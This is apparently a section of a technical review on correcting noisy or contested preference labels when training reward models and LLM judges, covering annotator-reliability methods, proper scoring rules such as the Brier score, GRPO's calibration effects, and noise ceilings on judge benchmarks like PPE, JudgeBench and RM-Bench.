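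In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, one of the methods that failed to make up for wrong math labels was given the true error rate. Gupta and Joshi identify this method as the forward correction. An error rate doesn't show which labels are wrong, so other methods try to estimate how far to trust each label.

### Rating the annotators

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with that guess, then makes a new guess that gives more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If the two labels are equally common, one annotator who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are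 each right 60% of the time.

This needs several votes on the same items. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, use the predictions of the model in training in place of the missing votes. Let m be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

w = mη ÷ [mη + (1 − m)(1 − η)].

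If an annotator is 80% reliable and the model gives the recorded choice a 60% chance, w is 86%. If the model gives it 10%, w falls to 31%, and training pushes mostly toward the other answer. The method then updates the annotator's reliability to the average w over their labels. Cao and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reliability if the model's probabilities are already accurate. But if the model is consistently biased, the method will lower its reliability estimates for annotators who disagree with the model, a weakness it shares with replacing labels by the model's own majority answer.

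Cao and colleagues tested the method on direct preference training, in which a chatbot learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their chatbots gained up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4 on Arena-Hard, two tests that compare chatbots' answers. They also ran controlled experiments to check that the method recovers annotators' reliability.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

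Some pairs are easier to mislabel than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability ε that each pair's label is flipped, based on the length of the answers, how predictable their words are and how strongly the model favors one of them. Its method, FA-DPO, alternates between training the model and training this estimate.

The estimate, ε, changes how much the model learns from each label. Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a 20% chance. Ordinary direct preference training gives that label a weight of 0.8, while FA-DPO with an ε of 0.2 gives it a weight of 0.3. At an ε of 0.5 the weight is zero, and above 0.5 the method trains the model toward the opposite answer.

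To test this, the researchers built a separate model of the same general form and flipped the label of every pair it gave a high flip probability. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model then agreed with unaltered test labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model. The middle column shows the results of Natarajan's correction with one flip rate for all pairs.

| Labels flipped | No correction | One flip rate | FA-DPO |
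|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Correcting with a single flip rate for all labels did worse than no correction when 40% of labels were flipped, so it matters which labels are wrong. But the tests favored FA-DPO, because the flips followed features like those it was designed to detect. Xu and colleagues let it use only length in these tests, yet its estimates closely tracked the true flip probabilities (R² = 0.874). With no flips added, FA-DPO improved accuracy by almost five points, but the chatbot's win rate was practically unchanged, at 66.9% compared with 67.0%.

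FA-DPO also cannot detect the kind of length bias that could mislead a judge, because its features include how much the two answers differ in length but not which one is longer. It can learn that annotators make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not that those mistakes favor the longer answer.

### Ignoring suspect labels

Pan and colleagues, whose estimates of noise in public datasets came from Cleanlab, also propose a method called SelectiveRM that leaves suspicious examples out of training. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here it matches recorded labels to the model's predictions, and the cost of a match is

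difference in meaning between the two texts + difference between the label and the prediction.

Matching a label that contradicts the model's predictions for similar texts carries a high penalty. The method matches only a chosen share of the data and ignores the rest. In practice, the ignored share should be about the share of wrong labels.

The researchers turned ratings of single answers into good-or-bad labels, flipped some of them and trained small scalar reward models. R², the share of variation in the clean labels that the model explains, rose from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The benefit was smaller when they used the two PKU-SafeRLHF models to train a chatbot based on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score on the HarmBench safety test rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

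Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent with their neighbors than wrong ones. If annotators regularly pick the longer answer without reading it, their errors will be consistent with each other and pass the test, while a careful minority's labels will look like outliers.

### Anchoring on a few clean labels

Noisy labels alone generally don't contain enough information to determine each example's flip rate. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore add a small set of trusted labels, which they suggest getting from experts or repeated annotation. A small network estimates two flip rates for every text, one in each direction. The researchers use these rates to undo the noise, then adjust the network until the recovered labels agree with trusted labels on similar texts. They then train the reward model with Natarajan's loss, using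 a separate correction for each text.

The researchers reserved 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the others, using a reward model's predictions to determine which were more likely to be flipped. Plain training on HelpSteer gave an R² of −0.187, worse than always guessing the average. CleanRM reached 0.343, but only 0.100 when the researchers replaced the individual flip rates with a single one. Using a single rate therefore produced slightly more than half of the improvement over plain training, and estimating where the errors were produced the rest.

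The available evidence covers quite different kinds of training:

| Method | What the researchers trained | Source of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues | Models solving math and programming problems | Injected flips and real reward models |
| Forward and backward correction, Cai and colleagues | Models solving math problems | Injected flips and real checkers |
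| Robust Preference Optimization, Cao and colleagues | Chatbots, by direct preference training | Controlled tests and standard benchmarks |
| FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues | Chatbots, by direct preference training | Mostly injected flips |
| SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues | Scalar reward models | Injected flips |
| CleanRM, Pan and colleagues | Scalar reward models | Injected flips |

None of these experiments trained a judge with a label-matching reward.

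### Is there a correct label to recover?

Experiments that deliberately flip labels can't test whether a correct label exists, because they treat the original label as correct. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes random flipping as a standard protocol, meant to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". This treats an annotator's unusual but sincere opinion the same as an accidental click. Xu and colleagues also removed UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores from the training data before adding flips, and from the test set, so their results show little about such pairs.

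Cao and colleagues write that structured disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that fits a single preference model. An annotator who always prefers the warmer condolence note, when most people prefer the restrained one, will therefore look unreliable. The method may then discount that person's labels on medical questions too.

CleanRM gives a very similar example of noise, in which one reply to a user offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues call both replies appropriate and say that "neither criterion is universally dominant", yet they suppose that the true preference favors the practical reply and treat votes for the empathetic one as noise. Trusted labels wouldn't settle which reply is better, because an expert would only add another opinion. The tastes of whoever labeled the trusted 5% could become the standard for the rest.

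Under this assumption, if 60% of labels on a contested pair favor answer A and the flip rate is e, the estimated true share of people who prefer A is (0.6 − e) ÷ (1 − 2e).

| Assumed flip rate | Estimated share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 100% |

The labels fit every row equally well. Assuming that one answer must be correct means choosing the last row, where support for A is unanimous and the error rate is 40%.

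A scalar reward model that starts with a reasonable estimate of 60% would then learn 100%. A judge trained on label matching already earns the most by always choosing A, but the correction makes it learn to do so faster. If a new annotator labels the pair each time, the slope of the judge's expected reward against its probability of choosing A rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1, the same as for a pair on which everyone agrees. If the dataset stores only one label and that label is B, a method that estimates flip rates pair by pair might ignore or reverse it. This would help a judge meant to predict the majority, but it treats the 40% who sincerely chose B as though they had misread the answers.

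### Keeping only the pairs that people agree on

Removing disputed pairs avoids inventing a correct answer for them. Developers already use this remedy for judges. Li and colleagues trained their story judge partly on pairs that several language models agreed on, and HelpSteer3-Preference leaves out pairs on which its human annotators were split.

The filter works very well against careless mistakes. Suppose three annotators each have a 10% chance of mislabeling a pair with a clear answer, and a developer keeps only unanimous pairs. About 73% of the pairs remain, and only about one in 700 of those has the wrong label.

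Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree is less effective when the pairs are contested. If people split 60/40, three annotators will agree by chance 28% of the time, and in 23% of those cases they will have chosen the minority's answer. These pairs stay in the dataset and look as certain as the rest. Agreement between language models is even weaker evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

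When the filter does remove a pair, its label can't teach the judge the wrong answer, but the judge also learns nothing from that pair about what people think. It will still have to choose between condolence notes. It may apply a rule it learned from clear pairs, such as preferring the more detailed answer, or fall back on whatever the original model favored.

### When the assumption is sound

Many wrong labels, such as those caused by an overlooked unit or a click on the wrong button, do have a correction everyone would accept. For these labels, it makes sense to speak of a flip rate, to trust careful annotators more and to use a small set of checked labels as a standard. Rechecking labels may work better than any adjustment to training. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking was the only remedy shown to work on wrong reference answers in mathematics.

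Natarajan's correction can preserve differences of opinion if the error rate e counts only labels that differ from what the annotator would choose on reflection. Suppose people really split 60/40 over the condolence notes and record the wrong choice 10% of the time. The labels then split 58/42, and the correction gives (0.58 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.6, which is the real split. Estimating e requires asking the same people again.

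A scalar reward model could learn the corrected 60% as a probability, but a judge trained to match labels cannot express that probability in its verdict.

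## Can a judge be trained to report how divided people are?

A judge can report a preference split by stating a probability instead of naming a winner. For the two condolence notes, it might write that 60% of people would choose the restrained one. Training then requires a proper scoring rule, which scores stated probabilities so that the judge does best on average by reporting its actual estimate.

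The Brier score, which comes from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, is a common choice. As a reward it is

1 − (s − y)²,

where s is the share of people the judge says would choose answer A, and y is 1 if the label is A and 0 if it is B. If a share p of people really prefer A and the label comes from one of them at random, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (s − p)².

Only the last term depends on what the judge states, and it costs nothing when s equals p. On a 60/40 pair, the rewards are:

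| Stated share for A | Reward if the label is A | Reward if the label is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Under a label-matching reward, the judge would do best by always choosing A. Under this reward, reporting certainty gets the lowest score of the four options. But the incentive is weak near the optimum, since reporting an even split lowers the reward by only 0.01.

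The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, is also proper. It is the cross-entropy loss of scalar reward models with the sign reversed, so learning a split from single choices is an existing idea newly applied to a judge that reasons in writing.

### Why one label per pair can be enough

A forecast of a 60% chance of rain can't be checked against a single day, but many such forecasts can be checked against how often it rained. Preference labels can test a judge's stated probabilities in the same way if the reward treats each label as one draw from a population rather than as the correct answer. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 labels on pairs of condolence notes favored the restrained note. A judge that can't tell the pairs apart gets the most reward by stating a 60% chance that the restrained note is preferred every time.

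The argument depends on the judge learning from similar pairs. If it memorizes the label on each pair, it can state 0% or 100% and get the full reward of 1. Even if it doesn't memorize them, it learns the split in the labels, including the errors, so a developer still has to correct for the error rate.

News events are a good test because each happens only once. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about such events. They measured expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. On 965 new questions, the error fell from 11.0 points before training to 5.7 with the Brier reward and 4.3 with the logarithmic reward. It fell only to 9.5 with a third proper rule, which gives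 most weight to probabilities near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences may be chance, but rules with the same ideal answer clearly don't always produce equally good forecasters.

A judge could also keep giving plain verdicts, with the split across its rollouts showing how divided people are. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision-making model whose reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the probability the model gave its answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and a judge chooses A in 80% of rollouts. Choosing A then earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, and choosing B earns 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. Training makes B more common until the rollouts split 60/40, where both verdicts earn zero on average. A judge that reasons before answering would have to estimate these probabilities from its rollouts, and eight rollouts give only a rough estimate.

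### How GRPO can undo the incentive

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a proper scoring rule back into a reward for certainty. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60/40, and half of a judge's rollouts state 60% for A while the other half state 70%. Before the division, the 70% rollouts earn 0.07 more when the label is A, and the 60% rollouts earn 0.13 more when it is B. On average, the 60% rollouts correctly earn 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01 more per label.

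After GRPO standardizes the rewards, the better half of each group gets an advantage of +1 and the worse half gets −1, regardless of the label. This removes the larger penalty for overconfidence. Sixty percent of labels now push the judge toward 70% and 40% push it equally hard toward 60%, so its stated share rises. The same thing happens at 80% and 90%, and the judge ends up near certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this with the logarithmic score. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, each with its own true probability, GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest number available. Calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, and the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy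 was almost the same in both versions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. They didn't train a model with the Brier score, but their calculations show the same bias for it.

This is easily fixed by using a variant such as Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. Turtel and colleagues did this and also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, because that penalty gives the model an incentive to state something other than its best estimate. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* also leaves out the division when training its judge, for a related reason. The judge's reward includes a term for closeness to the recorded scores. In 78% of groups every rollout picks the same side, so the rewards differ only in that term, and dividing would magnify tiny differences.

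### Training a judge on single labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges with both the Brier and the logarithmic reward. They prove that a judge gets the highest average reward only if every rollout gives the same readable number and that number is the true split. With the Brier reward, inconsistency lowers the average reward by exactly the variance of the judge's numbers. A judge that gives 40% in half its rollouts and 80% in the rest averages the correct 60%, but its average reward is 0.72 instead of the 0.76 it would get by always giving 60%. The proof describes the best possible judge but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

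For their experiments, the researchers bought the same number of labels in two ways. They used 50,000 pairs with one label each for reinforcement learning, and 5,000 pairs with ten labels each for supervised training, in which the model imitates text containing the observed share. Every training pair appeared in both orders. They tested the judges on 1,000 other pairs with ten labels each. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google:

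| Method | Mean squared error against the split | Agreement with the majority | Calibration error | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with reasoning, no training | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 80.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 79.6% |
| Supervised, 5,000 pairs | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 83.8% |
| Logarithmic reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 87.8% |
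| Brier reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 89.3% |

Temperature scaling uses a single fitted constant to make a model's probabilities less extreme, without retraining the model. The resulting probabilities were closer to the actual splits among people than those produced by supervised training.

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error, 0.076, but that is still large. Its square root is 0.28, so the judge was typically off by something like 28 percentage points, compared with 31 for supervised training. Much of this error could come from a few pairs where the judge confidently preferred the response that most people rejected. Some also comes from the test, because the sampling error in ten labels adds 0.024 to the squared error on a 60/40 pair.

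The calibration column is harder to use because Li and colleagues calculated it against the majority label rather than the split in people's labels. A perfect judge that states 60% on every 60/40 pair would always match the majority, so it would count as underconfident by 40 points. Temperature scaling's slightly better score in that column therefore matters little.

Position bias fell sharply, especially in a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. It gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 64.0% of pairs with prompting and 90.1% with the Brier reward. The probabilities it stated for a pair in the two orders should add up to 100%, and the average discrepancy from that total fell from 31 points to 10.

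The scoring rule may not account for all of this. The experiment didn't include a judge trained on the same 50,000 pairs with a label-matching reward, which might also have improved agreement and reduced position bias. The researchers used GRPO and don't report removing its division by the standard deviation. If they kept it, it may have made the judges more extreme than intended, and removing it could improve the results.

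When trained with the Brier reward, Qwen did worse with the 5,000 pairs labeled ten times each than with 50,000 pairs labeled once each. A wider variety of pairs evidently helped more than a precise measure of how people split on each one. For a fixed budget, this favors collecting single labels for training and saving repeated labels for the test set.

### Were the splits human?

The labels in that experiment came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, rather than from people. The model wrote them while playing one of seven personas chosen at random, such as a safety advocate, an empathetic communicator or a champion of concision. One persona, an everyday user, had four times the weight of each of the others. The judges therefore learned how one model's answers vary with its instructions. People's preferences may vary less predictably, and another language model could be easier for a judge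 to imitate than a group of people.

On PandaLM, one of two further tests that used human choices, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority of three annotators 73.2% of the time, and the one trained with the logarithmic reward did so 73.6% of the time. Both did better than GPT-4 but worse than JudgeLRM, though the papers may have scored the test differently. These results are good evidence that the training carried over to people's choices, but the test measures only whether the judge picks the winner.

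The other test uses something a little closer to a human split. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, people chose the older of two Gemma models 43.4% of the time. The best of the trained judges predicted 36.6%, a miss of 6.8 points, while an untrained judge missed by 16 to 31 points depending on how it was prompted. But these figures are averages over the prompts, so errors on individual pairs can cancel out.

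A direct test would be to train a judge on one human vote per pair, then have it estimate what share of people prefer each option in new pairs and compare its estimates with many people's votes. Until someone runs this test, the evidence that a judge can learn how divided people are from single labels consists of the proof and results from simulated annotators.

### Adding a confidence to the verdict

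Some uses still need the judge to name a winner. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a reward called RLCR that combines a correct answer with an honest confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. They prove that the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct. That average works out to the square of the chance. Applied to a 60/40 pair, choosing A with 60% confidence earns 0.36, choosing A with full confidence earns 0.20, and choosing B with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

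The logarithmic score can fail in this role because it may reward a model more for an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, than for an honest guess. When the researchers trained a model to predict draws from five options, the version using the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer almost every time and had zero accuracy, while the version using the Brier score reached 34.4%. This is less of a risk for a judge because it has only two verdicts. An honest judge receives the same confidence penalty for either, so the majority's choice always earns more. It could avoid that penalty only by giving an invalid verdict, which developers can penalize.

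The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs to create uncertainty. On the original questions, calibration error was 0.37 with an ordinary correctness reward and 0.03 with their reward, while accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other datasets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high enough to mislead users often.

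HotpotQA questions have right answers, so these results show that a model can learn to report its own chance of being right. A judge of condolence notes would instead have to report how divided people are about a note.

### Rewarding a match with annotators' votes

When several people have labeled each item, the reward can use their actual split. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* for sarcasm, positive or negative emotion, and offensive language, with three to six annotators per item. They first trained the model by imitation to give a label, reasons and a confidence. They then used GRPO with a reward of 1 minus the gap between the share the model stated and the share observed among annotators, plus a score for the reasons.

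The table gives the average gap in percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Sarcasm | Emotion | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching the majority label | 21.8 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Imitation of labels, reasons and confidence | 15.8 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| Full method | 14.6 | 14.7 | 16.0 |

Most of the improvement occurred without the new reward. Ni and colleagues likewise found that larger models and added examples worked no better than fine-tuning small models on a few thousand human labels. The first row is also a weak baseline, because that model hadn't been trained to state its confidence before the test. The full method was slightly more accurate than the label reward on all three tasks.

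This reward would fail with one label per pair, because the absolute gap isn't a proper score for a single draw. It gives the same average reward as label matching, so on a 60/40 pair the model would do best by stating 100%. Using several annotators doesn't entirely remove the problem. If 90% of people would call a remark offensive, five annotators are unanimous 59% of the time, and a model that gives all such remarks the same estimate would do best by stating 100%. Squaring the gap fixes the problem in both cases.

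### Whose split, and on which pairs?

A reported share of 60% means little unless the reader knows which population it describes. The scoring rule trains the judge to report the split among whoever supplied the labels, whether they are American contractors, visitors to a French website or seven personas. If half the users are in a group where 90% prefer the warmer note and half are in one where 30% do, a judge that reports 60% is correct for users overall but off by 30 points for each group.

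Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, try to make predictions reliable within groups as well as overall. For preference pairs, they train a scalar reward model that accounts for the human value behind each choice and learns a separate confidence level for each value. They then plot predicted against observed frequencies for each value and fit a line, whose slope should be 1. On HH-RLHF, a model that ignored values had an average slope of 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across values. Their model had an average slope of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and accuracy rose from 61% to 64%. But the value has to be identified before the model can predict. HH-RLHF also has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't be used to measure how many people hold each value.

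A calibrated judge can still be inaccurate on individual pairs. Calibration only requires that among the pairs where a judge says 60%, about 60% of labels favor A. Half of those pairs could be 90/10 and half 30/70. In data that contains every pair in both orders, a judge that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier reward does penalize such a judge, because it depends on how far the judge's answer is from the split on each pair. But a judge can earn a higher reward only if it can distinguish pairs with different splits.

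### The judge's doubt and people's disagreement

Suppose a judge outputs 60% for the condolence notes because it has learned that people split that way. It also outputs 60% for the two answers about medicine because it can't determine which dose is right. Everyone who checked the dose would choose the same answer, so the true split is 100/0. If the judge picks the right side in 60% of such cases, outputting 60% still earns the highest average reward, 0.76, the same as for the condolence notes.

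Li and colleagues say their judges' numbers measure human disagreement, not the judge's own ignorance. This holds for the ideal judge in their proof, which has the true split for every item, but a real judge's number reflects both. Ni and colleagues point out that a model's certainty can also be mistaken for human agreement. In their example, 40% of annotators rejected the majority's label on an item. A model might be almost certain which label was more common, and reading that certainty as a forecast of the split would hide the disagreement.

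Two labels on the same pair would help distinguish disagreement among people from the judge's own uncertainty. If people split 60/40, two random annotators agree 52% of the time. If everyone agrees and only the judge is unsure, they agree 100% of the time. A judge could therefore also be trained, using a proper scoring rule, to predict whether two annotators will agree. Single labels can't distinguish these cases, however many pairs there are. Even knowing that people split 60/40 isn't enough to tell whether they hold firm, opposing preferences or are individually unsure.

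### What should a chatbot do with a reward of 0.6?

Developers can use a stated share directly as the reward for a chatbot's answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) similarly uses a judge's score between 0 and 1, but standardizes the scores within each group of answers, as standard GRPO does. This discards most of what a judge would add by reporting how divided people are. If half the answers in a group earn 0.6 and half earn 0.4, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had earned 0.99 and 0.01.

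Without the division, the size of the majority matters if training also penalizes drift from the original chatbot. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to write either condolence note, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. With rewards of 0.6 for the restrained note and 0.4 for the other, it would settle at writing the restrained note 73% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, from a judge that only names the winner, it would do so over 99% of the time. Without a penalty, the chatbot gets the most reward in both cases by always writing the restrained note.

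Even the gentler result may not be what users want, because someone who prefers the warmer note gains little from a chatbot that writes one 27% of the time. The chatbot could ask which tone they want, but the judge will reward that question only if it predicts that people would prefer the question to a finished note. The prompted judge that Zhang and colleagues tested scored clarifying questions lower than answers that covered several interpretations.

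## What do a judge's test scores show?

Developers usually test a judge the way they train it, by counting how often its verdicts match recorded labels. If people supplied the labels, the test contains the same kinds of mistakes and minority opinions as the training data, so even an ideal judge will disagree with some of the labels. The highest accuracy any judge could reach on a test is called the test's noise ceiling.

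A judge matches the most labels by always choosing the more popular answer, so its best possible score on a pair is the share of people who prefer that answer. Its best possible score on the whole test is the average of these shares. Calculating that average requires knowing how people's preferences split on every pair, but most tests provide at most the rate at which two annotators agree.

### Two ceilings for one agreement rate

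Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. Perhaps every pair has a right answer, and each annotator independently finds it with the same probability r. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.73, and r = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) ÷ 2 = 0.84.

A judge that is always right would then match 84% of the labels.

But perhaps people are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two annotators would then agree on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, which again comes to 73%. A judge can match at most half the labels on the evenly split pairs, so its maximum score is also 73%.

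These two cases are the extremes. Let d be the gap between the shares of people who prefer each answer, so that d is 0.2 on a 60/40 pair. The agreement rate is the average of (1 + d²) ÷ 2, and the ceiling is the average of (1 + d) ÷ 2. For a given average of d², the average of d is lowest when every gap is 0 or 1 and highest when all the gaps are equal. If the agreement rate is a, the ceiling therefore lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2. For the 63% agreement on HH-RLHF, the ceiling is between 63% and 75%.

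A judge's score means different things at the two extremes. If every pair has a right answer, its true accuracy is

(score − (1 − r)) ÷ (2r − 1),

so a judge that matches 67% of the labels is really right on 75% of pairs. If the disagreement comes from even splits, the same 67% means that it picks the popular answer on 87% of the pairs that have one.

More labels per pair can show which case is closer to the truth, but three aren't enough. Three votes on two options are either unanimous or two to one, and the agreement rate already fixes how often each happens. With four votes, the two cases differ:

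| | Every pair has a right answer | 46% unanimous, 54% even splits |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 73% | 73% |
| Three annotators all agree | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Four annotators split two to two | 11% | 20% |
| Ceiling against one person's label | 84% | 73% |
| Ceiling against the majority of three | 93% | 73% |

MultiPref has four votes per pair, though some votes are ties. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that annotators preferred opposite responses in 45.6% of its pairs. Counting how many of those pairs split evenly and how many split three to one would considerably narrow the range for the ceiling on a judge's score.

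The ceiling depends only on how people split, so it is the same whether the minority made mistakes or has different tastes. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two.

### Correcting a score for travel plans

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a program for the travel company Trip.com that scores itineraries, and recruited 203 travel experts to check it. Three experts compared each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries and could choose either plan or neither. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time, and the program matched the experts' majority choice 60.29% of the time.

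The correction assumes that one of the three options is right and that mistakes fall evenly on the other two. Agreement between experts is then r² + (1 − r)² ÷ 2, which makes each expert right 83.9% of the time. If t is the program's true accuracy, it should match an expert at the rate

tr + (1 − t)(1 − r) ÷ 2.

Setting this equal to 60.29% gives t = 68.9%. Qu and colleagues report that the program reaches 82.1% (68.9/83.9) of the human ceiling.

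However, this formula applies to agreement with one expert's label, and the 60.29% measures agreement with the majority label of three experts. Under the researchers' assumptions, a majority label is right about 96% of the time where one exists, so there is little noise to correct. The program's true accuracy would be about 61% or 62%, not 69%.

The researchers also check their assumption by predicting how often all three experts should agree. They predict about 59%, and the observed rate is 59.0%. But the check hardly distinguishes their assumption from one in which expert opinion is unanimous on some pairs and evenly split between the two plans on the rest. That alternative predicts 57.5%, and the standard error with 1,468 pairs is 1.3 points. Under the alternative, the program would choose correctly on about 74% of the pairs that have a clear answer, so the choice of assumption moves the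 corrected score by more than ten points. The uncorrected score is also imprecise, and the researchers' 95% interval for it runs from 53% to 67%.

### Votes and answer keys

Benchmarks for judges take their labels either from people's votes or from answers known to be right or wrong. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark on which J1 made uneven gains, has a part of each kind. Frick, Li and colleagues built the human part in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) from 16,038 pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena, where 6,120 people had voted on answers to their own questions. They leave out ties when calculating accuracy.

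Frick and colleagues write that such a large set mitigates the noise in individual labels, which is true for averages. A panel of prompted judges that matched only 68.6% of the votes ranked the 20 chatbots in the data almost exactly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But more pairs only make a judge's score more precise. They don't raise the ceiling that label noise puts on that score, and nobody can calculate the ceiling for PPE because it has only one vote per pair.

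*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoids human votes because people facing a hard question may prefer an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and each of the 350 pairs combines a correct answer with an incorrect one. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style offers few clues to which is correct. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing scores about 25%. A score of 57% on JudgeBench is therefore further above chance than the same score on PPE.

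*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether style can mislead a judge. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), *RM-Bench* has about 1,330 prompts, each with three good answers and three bad ones. In each set of three, one answer is concise, one is detailed, and one is detailed and heavily formatted. Each good answer is compared with each bad one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the good answer has a plainer style than the bad one. Some prompts concern safety, where the right answer depends partly on a policy about what to refuse.

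Two papers from April 2026 report scores on both kinds of test for judges trained with GRPO. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, trained judges on human labels from HelpSteer3-Preference. They also trained them to compare two of their own analyses of a pair, one that had led to the labeled verdict and one that hadn't. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses no human labels. Its judge earns the reward for agreeing with the verdicts it has given most consistently, in the current rollouts and in earlier rounds of training, plus a small bonus if its reasons resemble those in its other rollouts. Both papers compare their method with ordinary label matching. These are the results for judges built on Qwen3-8B:

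| Judge | PPE, human votes | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, as tested in *ConsistRM* | 63.8% | 75.8% | 54.3% |
| Label matching | 65.4% | 78.2% | 55.4% |
| ConsistRM, no human labels | 67.7% | 78.3% | 56.9% |
| Starting model, as tested by Qin and colleagues | 62.9% | 78.5% | – |
| Label matching | 64.5% | 77.4% | – |
| ReflectRM | 64.0% | 82.7% | – |

The same starting model scored 2.7 points higher on RM-Bench in one paper than in the other, so only comparisons within a paper are reliable. Differences of one or two points on JudgeBench may also be due to chance, because it has only 350 pairs.

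ReflectRM gained 4.2 points on RM-Bench but only 1.1 on human votes, where ordinary label matching did slightly better. This is plausible because the two tests measure different skills. Learning to recheck arithmetic or trace a program will help a judge find more errors, but not choose between two condolence notes. RM-Bench also gives higher scores to judges that disregard formatting, but people often like formatting. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports RM-Bench and JudgeBench scores for its judge, but neither measures agreement with human votes.

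A judge may have learned more about preferences than a small gain on human votes suggests, because noise in the votes shrinks the measured gain. If two voters would agree on 73% of PPE's pairs and every pair had a right answer, a true gain of 4.2 points would be measured as 2.9. Human votes on PPE also reflect more than taste, since about 2,600 of its prompts are mathematical.

A gain on human votes also does not show that the judge learned from human labels. In ConsistRM, a Qwen judge rewarded for consistency matched more votes than one trained on people's choices, although a Llama judge rewarded for consistency matched slightly fewer (54.3% against 55.3%). The Qwen model had presumably learned a good deal about what people like before this training, and rewarding consistency helped it apply what it had learned.

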